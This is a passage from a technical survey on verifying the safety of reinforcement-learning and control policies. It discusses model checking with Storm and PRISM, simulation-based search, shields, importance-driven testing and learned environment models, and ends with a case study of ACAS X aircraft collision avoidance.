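Splitting requires a simulator that can resume from a saved state. Chance events must continue after that point, because otherwise every copy of a run would end the same way. Splitting also requires a measure of how close a run is to failure, such as the robustness described earlier. Uesato and colleagues did not compare their method with subset simulation, a related technique, because it needs intermediate stages and their failure signal was binary.

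### What the stated confidence covers

The confidence level accounts only for the error from using a limited number of random runs. It holds only if the simulator is accurate and the tester sampled conditions in proportion to how often they occur in use.

If the robot moves to a city where 30% of trips are icy, its crash probability rises to 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.0157, above the limit of 0.01. The earlier runs were correct for the old city. If the operator recorded the path conditions, reweighting those runs gives the new rate without further simulation. Reweighting can correct only for differences that the operator knows about and recorded.

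In their tests of the cart and the drone, Curcio and colleagues drew starting states uniformly from a region. Their certificate therefore bounds the average failure probability over that region. If the real drone usually starts near the edge, where it may be harder to control, it could fail more often than this bound.

An average failure rate can also hide a situation in which the policy always fails. If that situation occurs in one run out of 2,000 and the policy never fails otherwise, it has a 22% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure. The resulting claim that the failure rate is below one in a thousand would be true, even though the policy fails every time it meets that situation.

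More runs also can't correct an error in the simulator, such as the dry-road friction in the earlier braking example.

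## Methods that combine model checking and search

Several methods combine model checking and search to offset the weaknesses of each. Model checking can identify where to search, and simulated runs can be used to build or correct the model. The methods differ mainly in where the model comes from, which largely determines what a result proves about the policy.

### Checking a graph of recorded runs

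Le and colleagues begin with a fixed set of recorded runs. They turn the records into a graph with CAPS (Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summarization), a method designed to explain policies to people. The procedure has four steps:

1. Sort the recorded states into clusters, using thresholds on individual variables as a decision tree does.
2. Make each cluster a node and label it with facts that the user has defined, such as "at the start" or "very close to risk area".
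3. Connect two nodes if the policy moved from one to the other in the records, and estimate the probability of that move from how often it occurred.
4. Check the graph with Storm against a requirement written in PCTL.

If Storm reports a violation, the method stops and returns a counterexample whose labels an engineer can read. Otherwise it starts a search, because the records may not contain every dangerous situation.

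Clustering casts doubt on Le and colleagues' claim that a violation in the graph shows with certainty that the policy is unsafe. Suppose the delivery robot can enter a corridor by a west door or an east door, and passes close to a staircase only when it uses the east door. The records contain 50 runs from each door, and five of the runs from the east door end in a fall. If runs from both doors share one node in the corridor, the graph gives a fall probability of 5/100, or 0.05, for both doors. Separate estimates from the same records would be 0 for the west door and 0.10 for the east door.

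With a limit of 0.02, Storm would report a violation for the west door, where no robot ever fell. With a limit of 0.07, it would report no violation for the east door, where the robot falls too often. An engineer therefore has to confirm a reported violation in the simulator, and a report of no violation can be wrong even when the records contain the failures.

How the states are clustered makes a large difference. Le and colleagues replaced CAPS with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups states by distance, and kept the number of nodes about the same. They then measured how often a node's action matched the action the policy takes in that node's states.

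| Task | Agreement with CAPS | Agreement with k-means | Violations Storm found with k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation2 | 83% | 60% | 2 |
| Maze | 51% | 36% | 0 |
| Insulin dosing | 37% | 25% | 0 |

With CAPS, Storm found between 5 and 11 violations in each task. Le and colleagues attribute the difference to the closer match between the graph and the policy. The higher count doesn't prove this explanation, though it is plausible, because a badly merged graph can also contain violations that never occur under the policy. Even with CAPS, the graph doesn't match the policy in most nodes of the dosing task. Some of these mismatches may be small, since the policy chooses among 21 doses and being off by one dose level presumably counts as a mismatch.

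### Searching where the records are thin

The search uses two kinds of guidance. A neural network called a risk critic estimates the total future cost of taking action a in state s:

Q(s, a) = E[Σₜ γᵗ · c(sₜ, aₜ)].

Here c is the safety cost of a step, such as 1 for a collision, and the discount factor γ gives later costs less weight. Training moves the critic's estimate for each recorded step towards the cost of that step plus the discounted estimate for the next one. The critic therefore learns from simulated or recorded steps, not from the probabilities that Storm computes.

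The other guide is an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same records. If their outputs differ widely for a state, the records probably contain few states like it. The search starts from the riskiest states and mutates them, moving towards parts of the environment that the records cover poorly. For insulin dosing, the records might contain no meals eaten after exercise, for example.

Le and colleagues tested well-trained policies on three tasks. In Maze and Navigation2, the policy must reach a goal without hitting walls or obstacles, and in the dosing task it must keep a simulated patient's glucose in range. Storm reported violations in all three, so the method would normally have stopped there. Le and colleagues still ran the search with a budget of 100 runs and compared it with a search guided only by uncertainty and with DRLFuzz, a fuzzer guided by estimated risk but not by gaps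 in the records.

The uncertainty-based search found 94 violations in Maze and 86 in Navigation2, more than either alternative. On insulin dosing, DRLFuzz found the most, with 100. DRLFuzz was also the fastest, taking 2.5 seconds in Navigation2 and 22 seconds on insulin dosing, while the uncertainty-based search took up to 398 seconds.

Storm and the search count different things, so the roughly tenfold difference between their counts doesn't measure how much better search was than model checking. Each of Storm's violations is a route through the graph, which can stand for many different runs. The number of routes in a counterexample also depends on the limit, while the search's count depends on its budget. Another 100 runs might nearly double the search's count without the policy being any worse.

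The search's violation counts need checking because the published algorithm records a violation when the critic's estimate of risk is high, whether or not the policy hits a wall or the patient's glucose leaves the safe range. Some of the 94 violations in Maze may therefore be predictions that never came true. This also affects the claim that the search found its first violation in a single run in every task. Because the search starts where estimated risk is highest, it will almost inevitably record a violation straight away.

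Mutation can also produce a state that the policy would never reach, such as a position beside a wall at full speed. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* starts its tests near a run known to reach the goal, to avoid states from which failure is certain. Le and colleagues instead consider distance from the records an advantage. They measure it with the Mahalanobis distance, which is a point's distance from a set of data relative to the data's spread.

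On insulin dosing, the average distance was 5.8 for DRLFuzz's violations and more than 49 for those found by Le and colleagues. When they mutated states more often, at a setting of 20 instead of 1, their average distance rose to 534. The search may have found rare dangers that the records missed. But the mutations may also have combined glucose levels, gut absorption and meals in ways that no patient's body could produce, and the distance doesn't show which explanation is right.

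Which method found more varied violations depended on the task. On the dosing task, Le and colleagues' method found violations about twice as far apart as DRLFuzz's, but in Maze and Navigation2, DRLFuzz's were about twice as far apart. Le and colleagues suggest that some randomness in the search may help in simpler environments.

### The claimed guarantee

Le and colleagues state a guarantee for checking and search together: if unsafe runs exist, the probability of missing one is at most δ. They call it a PAC guarantee, short for "probably approximately correct". It depends on three assumptions:

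- Every unsafe run either appears in the graph or begins in a node that the method has flagged as high-risk.
- The critic's estimate is within εᵣ of the true value for every state and every action.
- The ensemble reports high uncertainty for states and actions unlike those in the records, and fails to do so with probability at most δ.

The search was meant to address the risk that the graph leaves out dangerous situations, but the assumption about the graph largely assumes this risk away. For instance, a graph built from the delivery robot's summer records has no node for an icy path, so there is nothing to flag, and the guarantee does not cover crashes on ice.

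Confirming that the critic is accurate everywhere would require already knowing the true risk everywhere. Even with a perfect critic, the search could miss improbable failures. For the delivery robot, a perfect critic would estimate the risk of driving at 0.001 on a clear path and 0.05 on ice. If the search records a violation only when the estimate exceeds 0.1, it will record neither, although the robot can crash in both places. The proof assumes that the critic will identify at least one risky step in every unsafe run, which is false for improbable failures.

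The bound also doesn't depend on εᵣ, so it would stay the same even if the critic's estimates were very inaccurate. Unlike the zero-failure rule from the previous section, the theorem gives the same δ regardless of the number of simulated runs. High uncertainty can mark an unfamiliar region for search, but the program still has to reach the region and run the policy from the right state within it.

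Taken literally, the formula bounds the probability that at least one unsafe run is missing from the set found, which is a stronger guarantee than finding one violation. In a task with continuous positions and speeds, the policy may have infinitely many unsafe runs, and a search with a budget of 100 can't record them all. The assumptions would have to be much more specific, and the bound would have to include the number of runs, before an operator could use it to approve a policy.

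### Adding a safety override

A shield is a program that monitors a policy during use and overrides actions that look too dangerous. In Le and colleagues' version, the shield gets a risk estimate from the risk critic before each action. If the estimate is above a threshold, a fallback policy chooses the action instead. The original policy needs no retraining.

Le and colleagues first train an adversary that seeks out danger, then train the fallback policy to behave as differently from it as possible. This doesn't always make the fallback safe. If a robot has walls on both sides and the adversary steers into the left one, the fallback could steer into the right one.

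With the shield, Storm found no violations in Maze or Navigation2. The search still found 63 violations in Maze, down from 94, and 57 in Navigation2, down from 86. Le and colleagues conclude that a policy with a shield can pass the formal check by mistake, and that a search is still needed afterwards.

The method rebuilds the graph after adding the shield. If none of the shielded runs in the new records ends in failure, the graph has no transition to an unsafe node, and Storm will compute a failure probability of zero. Failures can still be possible but too rare with the shield to appear in the records. This is the only experiment in which the two stages work in the intended order, where the policy passes Storm's check and the search then finds failures.

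The 63 and 57 remaining violations are uncertain for the same reason as the earlier counts, and also because the shield and the search both rely on the critic's estimate. When the estimate is high, the shield takes over and the search records a violation, so the search could count a state where the fallback policy is about to prevent the crash. The search could also miss a crash, because if the critic underestimates the risk in a state, the shield doesn't intervene and the search records no violation. A separate collision detector would show whether a crash occurred in either case.

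Le and colleagues did not test a shield on insulin dosing. Low glucose can result from a series of earlier doses, so changing the next dose may no longer help by the time the risk is obvious.

*Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) learns an MDP from an agent's recorded behaviour and uses it to build a shield that blocks unsafe actions. The shield can account for dangers further ahead than a warning based on the current state can, but it will not block a danger that is missing from the learned model.

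### Testing only the decisions that matter

Some methods start with a complete model, so they don't need to guess what the records left out. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, use an MDP of the environment to choose which decisions of the policy to test. In many states the choice of action barely affects safety, and testing the policy there would be a waste of effort. Their method, importance-driven testing, repeats five steps:

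1. For every state, compute the lowest and the highest failure probability that any policy could have from there.
2. Mark a state as safe if even the highest value is within the limit, and as unsafe if even the lowest value is above it.
3. Rank the states by how much the choice of action matters.
4. Ask the policy which action it takes in the highest-ranked states.
5. Remove all other actions from the MDP in those states.

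Let r(s, a) be the lowest failure probability that is still achievable after action a in state s. The importance of s is

rank(s) = maxₐ r(s, a) − minₐ r(s, a).

Pranger and colleagues write the formula in terms of the probability of staying safe, which gives the same ranking.

Suppose the delivery robot can drive on or turn back, and turning back ends the trip safely. The operator wants a crash probability of at most 0.003. On ice, driving on has a crash risk of 0.05 and turning back has none, so the importance of the decision is 0.05. On a clear path, the importance is 0.001. The program therefore tests the policy's decision on ice first.

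| What the test has shown | Lowest possible crash probability | Highest possible crash probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0.0059 | Undecided |
| The policy turns back on ice | 0 | 0.0009 | Meets the limit |
| The policy drives on ice | 0.0050 | 0.0059 | Breaks the limit |

A single query to the policy is enough to determine whether it meets the limit, whatever the policy outputs. The program never has to check what the policy does on a clear path. If the limit were 0.01, the program would need no queries, because even the worst possible policy would meet the limit.

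The verdicts are correct because the policy under test is always one of those the reduced MDP still allows. Its failure probability therefore lies between the lowest and highest values for those policies. Each test removes some alternatives, so the two values can only move closer together. If the program queries the policy in every state, only the policy's induced Markov chain remains and the values coincide. The program can stop much earlier, and the states it has already marked safe remain proven safe.

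The ranking also makes the program work backwards from a danger. If a car is 10 metres from a wall and has plenty of time to brake later, accelerating now makes no difference to the lowest achievable risk, so the decision's rank is zero. At 3 metres, the choice between braking and accelerating may decide whether the car crashes. Once a test shows that the policy accelerates at 3 metres, the program treats reaching that point as dangerous, and the decisions slightly farther from the wall become important.

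The formula doesn't account for how often a state occurs. If ice appeared on only one trip in a million, the decision on ice would still have a rank of 0.05. This makes sense when the aim is a verdict for every possible starting state. If the operator only wants the failure probability from the depot, the program may spend tests on situations that hardly affect that probability.

### How many tests importance saves

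Pranger and colleagues first tried the method on a small grid with lava surrounded by slippery tiles. The agent can stand on any of 49 squares and face in four directions, which gives 196 states. The agent must never enter the lava. They trained one policy from a single starting position and another from random starting positions.

For the policy trained from one position, the program needed 33 queries to classify all 196 states, 145 as safe and 51 as unsafe. When it chose states at random, it had to query almost all of them. The policy trained from random positions passed after one round in every state where safety was possible.

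A larger test used a 25,517-state model of a drone flying between buildings in the wind. The drone had to avoid collisions and stay within the boundaries with probability at least 0.95. The policies tested came from a formal design method rather than reinforcement learning, so they were supposed to be safe. At the three lower levels of wind noise, they met the requirement in every state where any policy could. At the next level, the program found 15 states where the policy broke the requirement although another policy could have met it, and at the highest level it found 775 such states.

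For comparison, Pranger and colleagues also ran random tests of at most three steps. With a budget of 50,000 queries, an average of 613 tests failed at the second-highest noise level, where only 15 states revealed a mistake by the policy. Most of the failed tests must therefore have been repeats, crashes that no policy could reliably prevent, or chance failures within the permitted 5%. Testers can use the model to tell these cases apart, which they couldn't do from a list of failures alone.

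The full method took between 4.5 and 40 minutes on the drone task, depending on the noise. Choosing states at random instead took between 30 and 67 minutes. Querying the policy took hardly any of this time (0.02 seconds out of 270 at a low noise level), so the saving came from fewer rounds of calculation. Making fewer queries would matter more for a policy that is slow to run, such as a large vision-language-action model.

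Importance-driven testing needs a complete MDP and, unlike COOL-MC, must solve all of it in each round. It therefore reduces the number of tests but doesn't avoid state explosion. It also handles only policies that always take the same action in a given state. Pranger and colleagues leave stochastic policies to future work.

### When clusters replace individual tests

For larger models, Pranger and colleagues group similar high-ranking states and test only a fifth of each group. They run the policy for several steps from each chosen state, instead of querying it for a single action. If any run fails, the program marks the whole group as unsafe. Otherwise, it marks the whole group as safe, including the untested states.

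They applied this to a trained policy for the Atari game Skiing, in a model with about 2.2 million states. With an average of 25 states per group, the program needed about a fifth as many tests as without grouping, and the total time fell from 127 to 86 minutes. The policy avoided collisions unless it started too close to an obstacle. Larger groups saved less, because a single failure led the program to treat more states as failing, and it then had to do more testing around them.

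Grouping states means the method can no longer prove safety, because the program tests only some of the states in each group. In a group of 25, it tests five. If exactly one of the 25 is unsafe, it has an 80% chance of missing that state, and if three are unsafe, it still has about a 50% chance of missing all of them. After a miss, it treats the whole group as safe in later rounds, which can also make earlier states look safer than they are. Pranger and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss unsafe behaviour in this way.

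### Learning a model from test runs

If no MDP is available, a program can learn one from simulated runs and then check it. *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues, 2023) presents one such method, CASTLE. Like CAPS, it clusters recorded states, but it can then split a cluster into several model states if what happens next depends on how the system reached that cluster.

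CASTLE first arranges the recorded runs in a tree, where runs that begin with the same clusters and actions share a branch until they differ. It then merges nodes whose futures look similar enough in a statistical test, which turns the tree into a compact MDP. In the corridor example, robots from the west and east doors start on separate branches, so CASTLE could detect that only one group is in danger.

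Whether it keeps the runs from the two doors separate depends on the amount of data. The classic test for this kind of merging uses Hoeffding's inequality. At the 0.005 significance level used in the CASTLE experiments, that test would not separate 0 falls in 50 runs from 5 falls in 50. It would need about 1,200 runs from each door to distinguish fall probabilities of 0 and 0.10, and about 120,000 to detect a difference of only 0.01, the kind of small difference that matters for rare failures. With fewer runs, it merges the two groups and averages their risks, as the simpler graph did.

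After learning the first model, CASTLE uses PRISM to compute the policy most likely to reach the goal in that model. It tries this policy in the simulator, adds the new runs to the data and learns the model again. Because the model is inexact, CASTLE tracks up to four model states that might match the simulator's current state, and gives more weight to those closest to what it observes.

Tappler and colleagues tested CASTLE on four standard control tasks. For Lunar Lander, they started with 2,500 runs containing about 560,000 steps and added 50 runs in each of 25 rounds. The final model had about 1,100 states. A policy computed from it landed successfully in 81% of runs when the researchers chose the input features by hand, but in only 35% when a program chose them. In the unsuccessful runs, the lander usually hovered near the landing site, and it never crashed. Each experiment took between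 60 and 90 minutes on a laptop.

Choosing features automatically can hide safety flaws. The program keeps the combinations of variables that best predict which action the recorded policy took. The delivery robot keeps driving whether the path is clear or icy, so the path's condition does not help predict its action. The program could therefore drop that variable, and the resulting model would not show that the robot fails to respond to ice, which is the flaw a tester most needs to find.

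The success rates show that the models were good enough to choose sensible actions, but the models may still predict failure probabilities inaccurately, and Tappler and colleagues give no formal bound on the error. Each round also gathers data with a policy computed to succeed, so the model may improve mostly along successful routes. A tester could instead compute the policy most likely to fail, but would then have less data about normal operation.

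The peer-reviewed version, *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (2024), uses the learned models to test other policies. In the procedure Muškardin describes in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning* (2024), the tester chooses a region of interest, and a policy computed from the learned model steers the simulated system there. The policy under test then takes over. Repeating this with two policies shows which fails more often from that region.

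Testing policies from the chosen regions revealed significant differences in failure frequency between pairs of policies. This use of a learned model is cautious because the failures occur in the simulator and not just in the model. If the model is wrong, a run may be wasted because the system doesn't reach the chosen region, but the tester won't record a false failure. However, a policy that fails more often from the chosen regions may still fail less often in normal use, because the tester chose where the runs began.

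### Building a policy that the checker can verify

*Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual order by producing a policy in a form that Storm can check. The policy is for a partially observable MDP (POMDP), so it doesn't see the full state. In the paper's example, a robot on a grid sees only the colour of its square. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. The robot may not notice a failed move if the square it was trying to reach has the same colour.

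The CPLUS method uses a planner that simulates possible futures to suggest an action for a given history of observations. A learning program queries the planner on various histories and generalises the suggested actions into a small controller with finite memory. Storm then computes the probability that this controller stays safe in the POMDP. If that probability is too low, Storm returns failing runs. CPLUS searches these runs for a point where the controller's action differs from the planner's, corrects the controller and repeats the check.

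For the grid, a controller with four memory states moves right three times, then alternates between two safe squares. All three moves succeed with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, after which the robot can stay safe forever. Storm checks the finished controller, the same one the robot will use, against the given POMDP, so the proof doesn't depend on how good the planner was or how well the learning program generalised.

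CPLUS may never produce a controller, but Chakraborty and colleagues prove that it will if the planner's own policy is safe enough and a controller with finite memory can represent that policy. No algorithm can solve every problem of this kind, so they recommend CPLUS as one tool among several.

The method designs a new policy rather than testing an existing one. In principle, a trained policy with memory could replace the planner, and CPLUS would then learn a finite copy of it. This would be useful because COOL-MC can't check policies with memory directly. But, as with the distilled policies described earlier, the guarantee would cover only the copy.

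### What a pass proves

The table compares what an engineer can conclude about a policy from each method, assuming that any model supplied at the start is correct.

| Method | Where the model comes from | After a reported failure | After a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | Recorded runs | The simulator must confirm it | No guarantee |
| Pranger and colleagues, without groups | Supplied | The policy breaks the limit | The policy meets the limit |
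| Pranger and colleagues, with groups | Supplied | Some states in the group may be safe | Untested states may be unsafe |
| Tappler and colleagues | Recorded and new runs | The simulator must confirm it | No guarantee |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Supplied | The program revises the controller | The new controller meets the limit |

When a learned model passes a check, separate evidence is needed that the model matches the system. Chakraborty and colleagues make this point about black-box checking, an older method that learns a model of a program and then checks it. Testing the match on random inputs can give a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee that the two rarely differ, but the model can still be wrong about the rare sequence that leads to a failure. In work on extracting models from recurrent neural networks, Muškardin found that such guarantees were not enough when the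 true model had a complex structure.

After the search, an operator with a simulator can apply the zero-failure rule to new random runs to get a guarantee that does not depend on the learned model. If Le and colleagues had seen no failures in 100 such runs, they could have claimed with 95% confidence that the failure probability in the simulator was below 3%. This claim would be weaker than "no violations", but it would hold even if the graph matched the policy poorly.

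## Aircraft collision avoidance examined by both methods

ACAS X warns pilots of an imminent mid-air collision and tells them to climb or descend. Researchers examined early versions of it with probabilistic model checking and simulation-based search. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) backed its development as a replacement for TCAS, which airliners have carried since 1993. According to *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010), engineers wrote the TCAS logic by hand over many years, and the reasons for some of its rules have been lost. The standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the successor in September 2018.

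Designers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory computed ACAS X's table of decisions by dynamic programming on an MDP, without any trial and error. The table is therefore not a learned policy, but like one, it assigns an action to every state. Researchers later trained neural networks to reproduce the table of ACAS Xu, a version for unmanned aircraft.

### A table computed from a model

The calculation works backwards from the moment when the two aircraft would be at the same point on a map. Let Tₜ(s, a) be the expected total cost of giving advisory a in state s, t seconds before that moment. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, give the formula

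Tₜ(s, a) = c(s, a) + E[minₐ′ Tₜ₋₁(s′, a′)], for t = 1, …, 40.

Here c(s, a) is the immediate cost of the advisory. New alerts and reversals from "climb" to "descend" have a cost, while returning to "clear of conflict" (no advisory) earns a small reward. At t = 0, only a near mid-air collision has a cost. In flight, the system interpolates between the nearest entries in the table and gives the advisory with the lowest expected cost. The table balances preventing collisions against avoiding unnecessary alerts, and it is optimal only for these costs and this model.

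### Model checking the table

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou didn't have access to the current version of ACAS X, so they rebuilt an earlier table from its published description. Their model has five variables: the height difference between the aircraft, their two climb rates, the previous advisory and the pilot's current response. Horizontal movement appears only as a 40-second countdown.

When ACAS X first advises a pilot to climb or descend, the pilot starts to follow the advisory with probability 1/6 in each second, so the average delay is five seconds. Until then, the aircraft's climb rate changes at random. The other aircraft's climb rate changes at random throughout the encounter.

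Von Essen and Giannakopoulou placed the continuous variables on a grid to get a finite model. The original table uses 21 values for each variable, so neighbouring heights are 100 feet apart. With 13 combinations of advisory and pilot response, and 40 time steps, the model has 21³ × 13 × 40 = 4,815,720 states. With 101 values for each variable, it has 535,756,520 states.

Most next states fall between grid points, so the model divides their probability among the neighbouring points. For example, a height difference of 130 feet counts as 100 feet with probability 0.7 and as 200 feet with probability 0.3. This method is not a sound abstraction, because it can overestimate or underestimate the risk. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou checked the approximation against random simulation of the same equations without a grid. The table gives the average probability of a near mid-air collision for aircraft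 that start on a collision course.

| Method | Probability |
|---|---|
| Model checking, heights 50 feet apart | 0.000485 |
| Model checking, heights 10 feet apart | 0.000290 |
| 38.8 million random runs, 95% interval | 0.000248 to 0.000258 |

The coarser grid gave almost twice the simulated probability, and even the finest gave a value about 15% too high. Overestimates are the safer kind of error, but von Essen and Giannakopoulou note that nothing guarantees that the errors will go in that direction.

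The first of the three PCTL requirements checked concerned the probability of a near mid-air collision, which was at most 0.00069 from any starting state. If the pilot always reacted immediately, the maximum was about 30,000 times lower, at 0.000000023. In one of the most likely remaining failures, the other aircraft begins to climb, then stops at exactly the moment ACAS X tells the pilot to descend.

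The second requirement concerned missing advisories:

P=? [ F ( P=1 [ X COC ] ∧ P>0.1 [ F NMAC ] ) ]

X means "in the next step", COC is "clear of conflict" and NMAC is a near mid-air collision. The formula expresses the probability of reaching a state where ACAS X will certainly give no advisory even though the probability of a near mid-air collision is above 0.1. This happens when both aircraft are in level flight, less than 100 feet apart in height and about 12 seconds or less from meeting. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou attribute the lack of an advisory to the costs. Presumably an alert at that point would add more cost than it would save by preventing collisions. The probability of getting into such a state was at most 0.3% from any starting state.

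The third requirement concerned split advisories, in which an alert stops and then starts again. In one example, ACAS X issued a climb advisory for two seconds, cancelled it, and issued a descend advisory one second later. A direct reversal has a high penalty, but cancelling the first alert and starting another has a lower penalty, which may encourage this behaviour.

A finer grid didn't automatically produce a safer table either. When von Essen and Giannakopoulou recomputed the table on finer grids with the original costs, the new tables had better total scores but gave fewer alerts and allowed more near mid-air collisions. The original costs no longer struck the same balance between the two. After adjusting the costs, von Essen and Giannakopoulou obtained a table on the finest grid with about 20% fewer near mid-air collisions than the original table and almost the same number of alerts.

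Existing model checkers couldn't handle this work. PRISM loaded a simplified version of the model, but von Essen and Giannakopoulou gave up on the analysis after ten minutes of preparation. They wrote their own program, which keeps the values for only one second of the countdown in memory and recalculates transition probabilities as needed. The search for better costs took about two days on up to 12 processor cores.

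### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely run that ends in failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method, and *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives a fuller account. The researchers tested prototype software supplied by the FAA, whose internal state they couldn't see.

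Their program controls the simulator only through its random seeds. Each seed determines the chance events of one second, such as a pilot's decision to turn, so replaying the same seeds recreates the same situation. The program builds a tree of seed sequences, a technique called Monte Carlo tree search:

1. Reset the simulator to the start of the encounter.
2. At each second, either try a new seed or reuse an earlier one from the same point in the tree.
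3. On reaching a sequence that isn't in the tree, add it and finish the run with random seeds.
4. Add up the rewards for the run and update the average reward of every choice along the way.
5. Repeat, and return the run with the highest total reward.

When the program reuses a seed x at point s, it picks the one with the highest value of

Q(s, x) + c · √(ln N(s) / N(s, x)),

where Q is the average total reward after that choice, N(s) is the number of visits to the point and N(s, x) is the number of times the program chose x there. The second term favours seeds that it has rarely tried.

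The reward for each step is

- R_E if the run ends with a near mid-air collision,
- −d if it ends without one, where d is the smallest distance between the aircraft during the run,
- log p(x | s) at every earlier step, where p is the probability density of the chance events x in state s.

As in the shortest-route method for counterexamples, the logarithms ensure that the more likely of two failing runs has the higher total. Like robustness, the distance d guides the search before it has found any failure. The first version of the reward lacked this guidance because it gave every harmless run minus infinity.

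Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 simulated runs for each, and found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them. In several of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude after ACAS X had given an advisory but before the pilot responded, so the pilot climbed or descended towards the other aircraft. Other failures involved sharp turns, sudden vertical manoeuvres, or pilots who moved against the advisory before obeying it.

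In 100 encounters between three aircraft, the program found 25 near mid-air collisions. Some revealed a flaw in how the aircraft's systems coordinate. The systems exchange messages in pairs to agree which aircraft climbs and which descends, and in rare cases all three receive conflicting messages. ACAS X then issued all three the same climb rate, so they came together without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it.

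The 18%, like a fuzzer's crash ratio, is not a failure rate. Lee and colleagues also cite a large simulation study in which a later version of ACAS X had a near mid-air collision in about 0.017% of nearly six million encounters, roughly a thousandth of the 18%. One of the failures has a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, which helps to rank it against other runs but is not a measure of how often such a failure would occur. That failure is also only the most likely one the program found in 2,000 runs, and there may be a likelier one.

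The search doesn't prove that the other 82 two-aircraft encounters were safe, but guidance helped. Random sampling found no near mid-air collisions in the same computing time, up to roughly 2,500 seconds on a laptop.

Lee and colleagues also used the method to compare ACAS X with TCAS. They ran both systems with the same seeds and rewarded runs in which only one of them failed. The program searched from 2,700 starting situations and found failures of ACAS X alone in 10 of them and of TCAS alone in 22. This agrees with the lower failure rate of ACAS X in random simulations, though the counts don't measure how much safer it is. The runs also showed that ACAS X tends to alert later than TCAS, which avoids unnecessary alerts but can leave too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

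### What each examination could find

| | Von Essen and Giannakopoulou | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Version of ACAS X | Table rebuilt from a publication | FAA prototype software |
| Aircraft | Two, one with ACAS X | Two or three, all with ACAS X |
| Movement | Vertical, with a countdown | Vertical and horizontal |
| Delay before the pilot follows a first advisory | Random, five seconds on average | Always five seconds |
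| The other aircraft's climbing rate | Known exactly | Estimated from altitude readings |
| Result | A probability for every state | One run per encounter |

Each study found failures that the other could not have found. In the model-checking study, most near mid-air collisions happened because the pilot reacted late or not at all. A pilot in that model has a 16% chance of still not following an advisory after ten seconds. In the stress tests, every pilot obeyed after a fixed delay, so the search could not produce such a case. The model checker could not find failures caused by sharp turns or by coordination among three aircraft, because its model included neither.

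Lee and colleagues could easily have added the missing pilot delays by making the delay random and letting the search control it. Adding turns to the model is much harder, because three more variables with 21 values each would increase the smallest model from 4.8 million states to about 45 billion. In *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer criticise earlier analyses of TCAS and ACAS X for severely restricting how the other aircraft may fly, which limits how far their guarantees apply in practice.

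Some differences between the findings may not be due to the methods. For example, Lee and colleagues don't report the missing advisories shortly before a collision, but they tested a different version of the system and searched only for near mid-air collisions. The computing times aren't comparable because one program calculated results for all states and the other searched a limited number of encounters. The two studies therefore can't show which method is better at finding failures in the same system.

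In a later study, *Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system*, Genin, Schmidt and colleagues (2016) used both model checking and simulation. They computed the probability of near mid-air collisions and the most likely sequences leading to them for every state of a Markov chain. They then confirmed many of their observations in more detailed simulations of the full system. Such simulations can show whether a failure depends on a simplification in the model.

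### Networks in place of the table

The ACAS Xu networks became a standard benchmark for verification tools. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* (Genin, Papusha and colleagues) counts about 50 safety properties that researchers have verified on collision-avoidance networks of this kind. One is that the network gives no alert if the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Such properties apply to single decisions rather than whole runs.

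Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, compute an upper bound on the failure probability over a whole encounter, using networks loosely inspired by ACAS X. Like MOSAIC, their program divides the states into cells and finds every advisory the network could give in each. It then computes

x(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σᵢ pᵢ · max x(c′),

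where A(c) is the set of possible advisories in cell c, pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, and the inner maximum covers all cells c′ that this outcome could reach.

Katz and colleagues treat the gaps between grid points differently from the 2014 study, which interpolates. Suppose an outcome could lead to a cell with a risk of 0.4 or to one with a risk of 0.1. Interpolation would give a value in between, while they use 0.4, so their result can't understate the risk in the model.

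The program also splits cells in which the network could give more than one advisory, as MOSAIC does, but it first runs the network at each cell's corners. If the advisories there differ, the program splits the cell without a slow call to the verification tool. Katz and colleagues report that the resulting guarantees were meaningful for their collision-avoidance networks.
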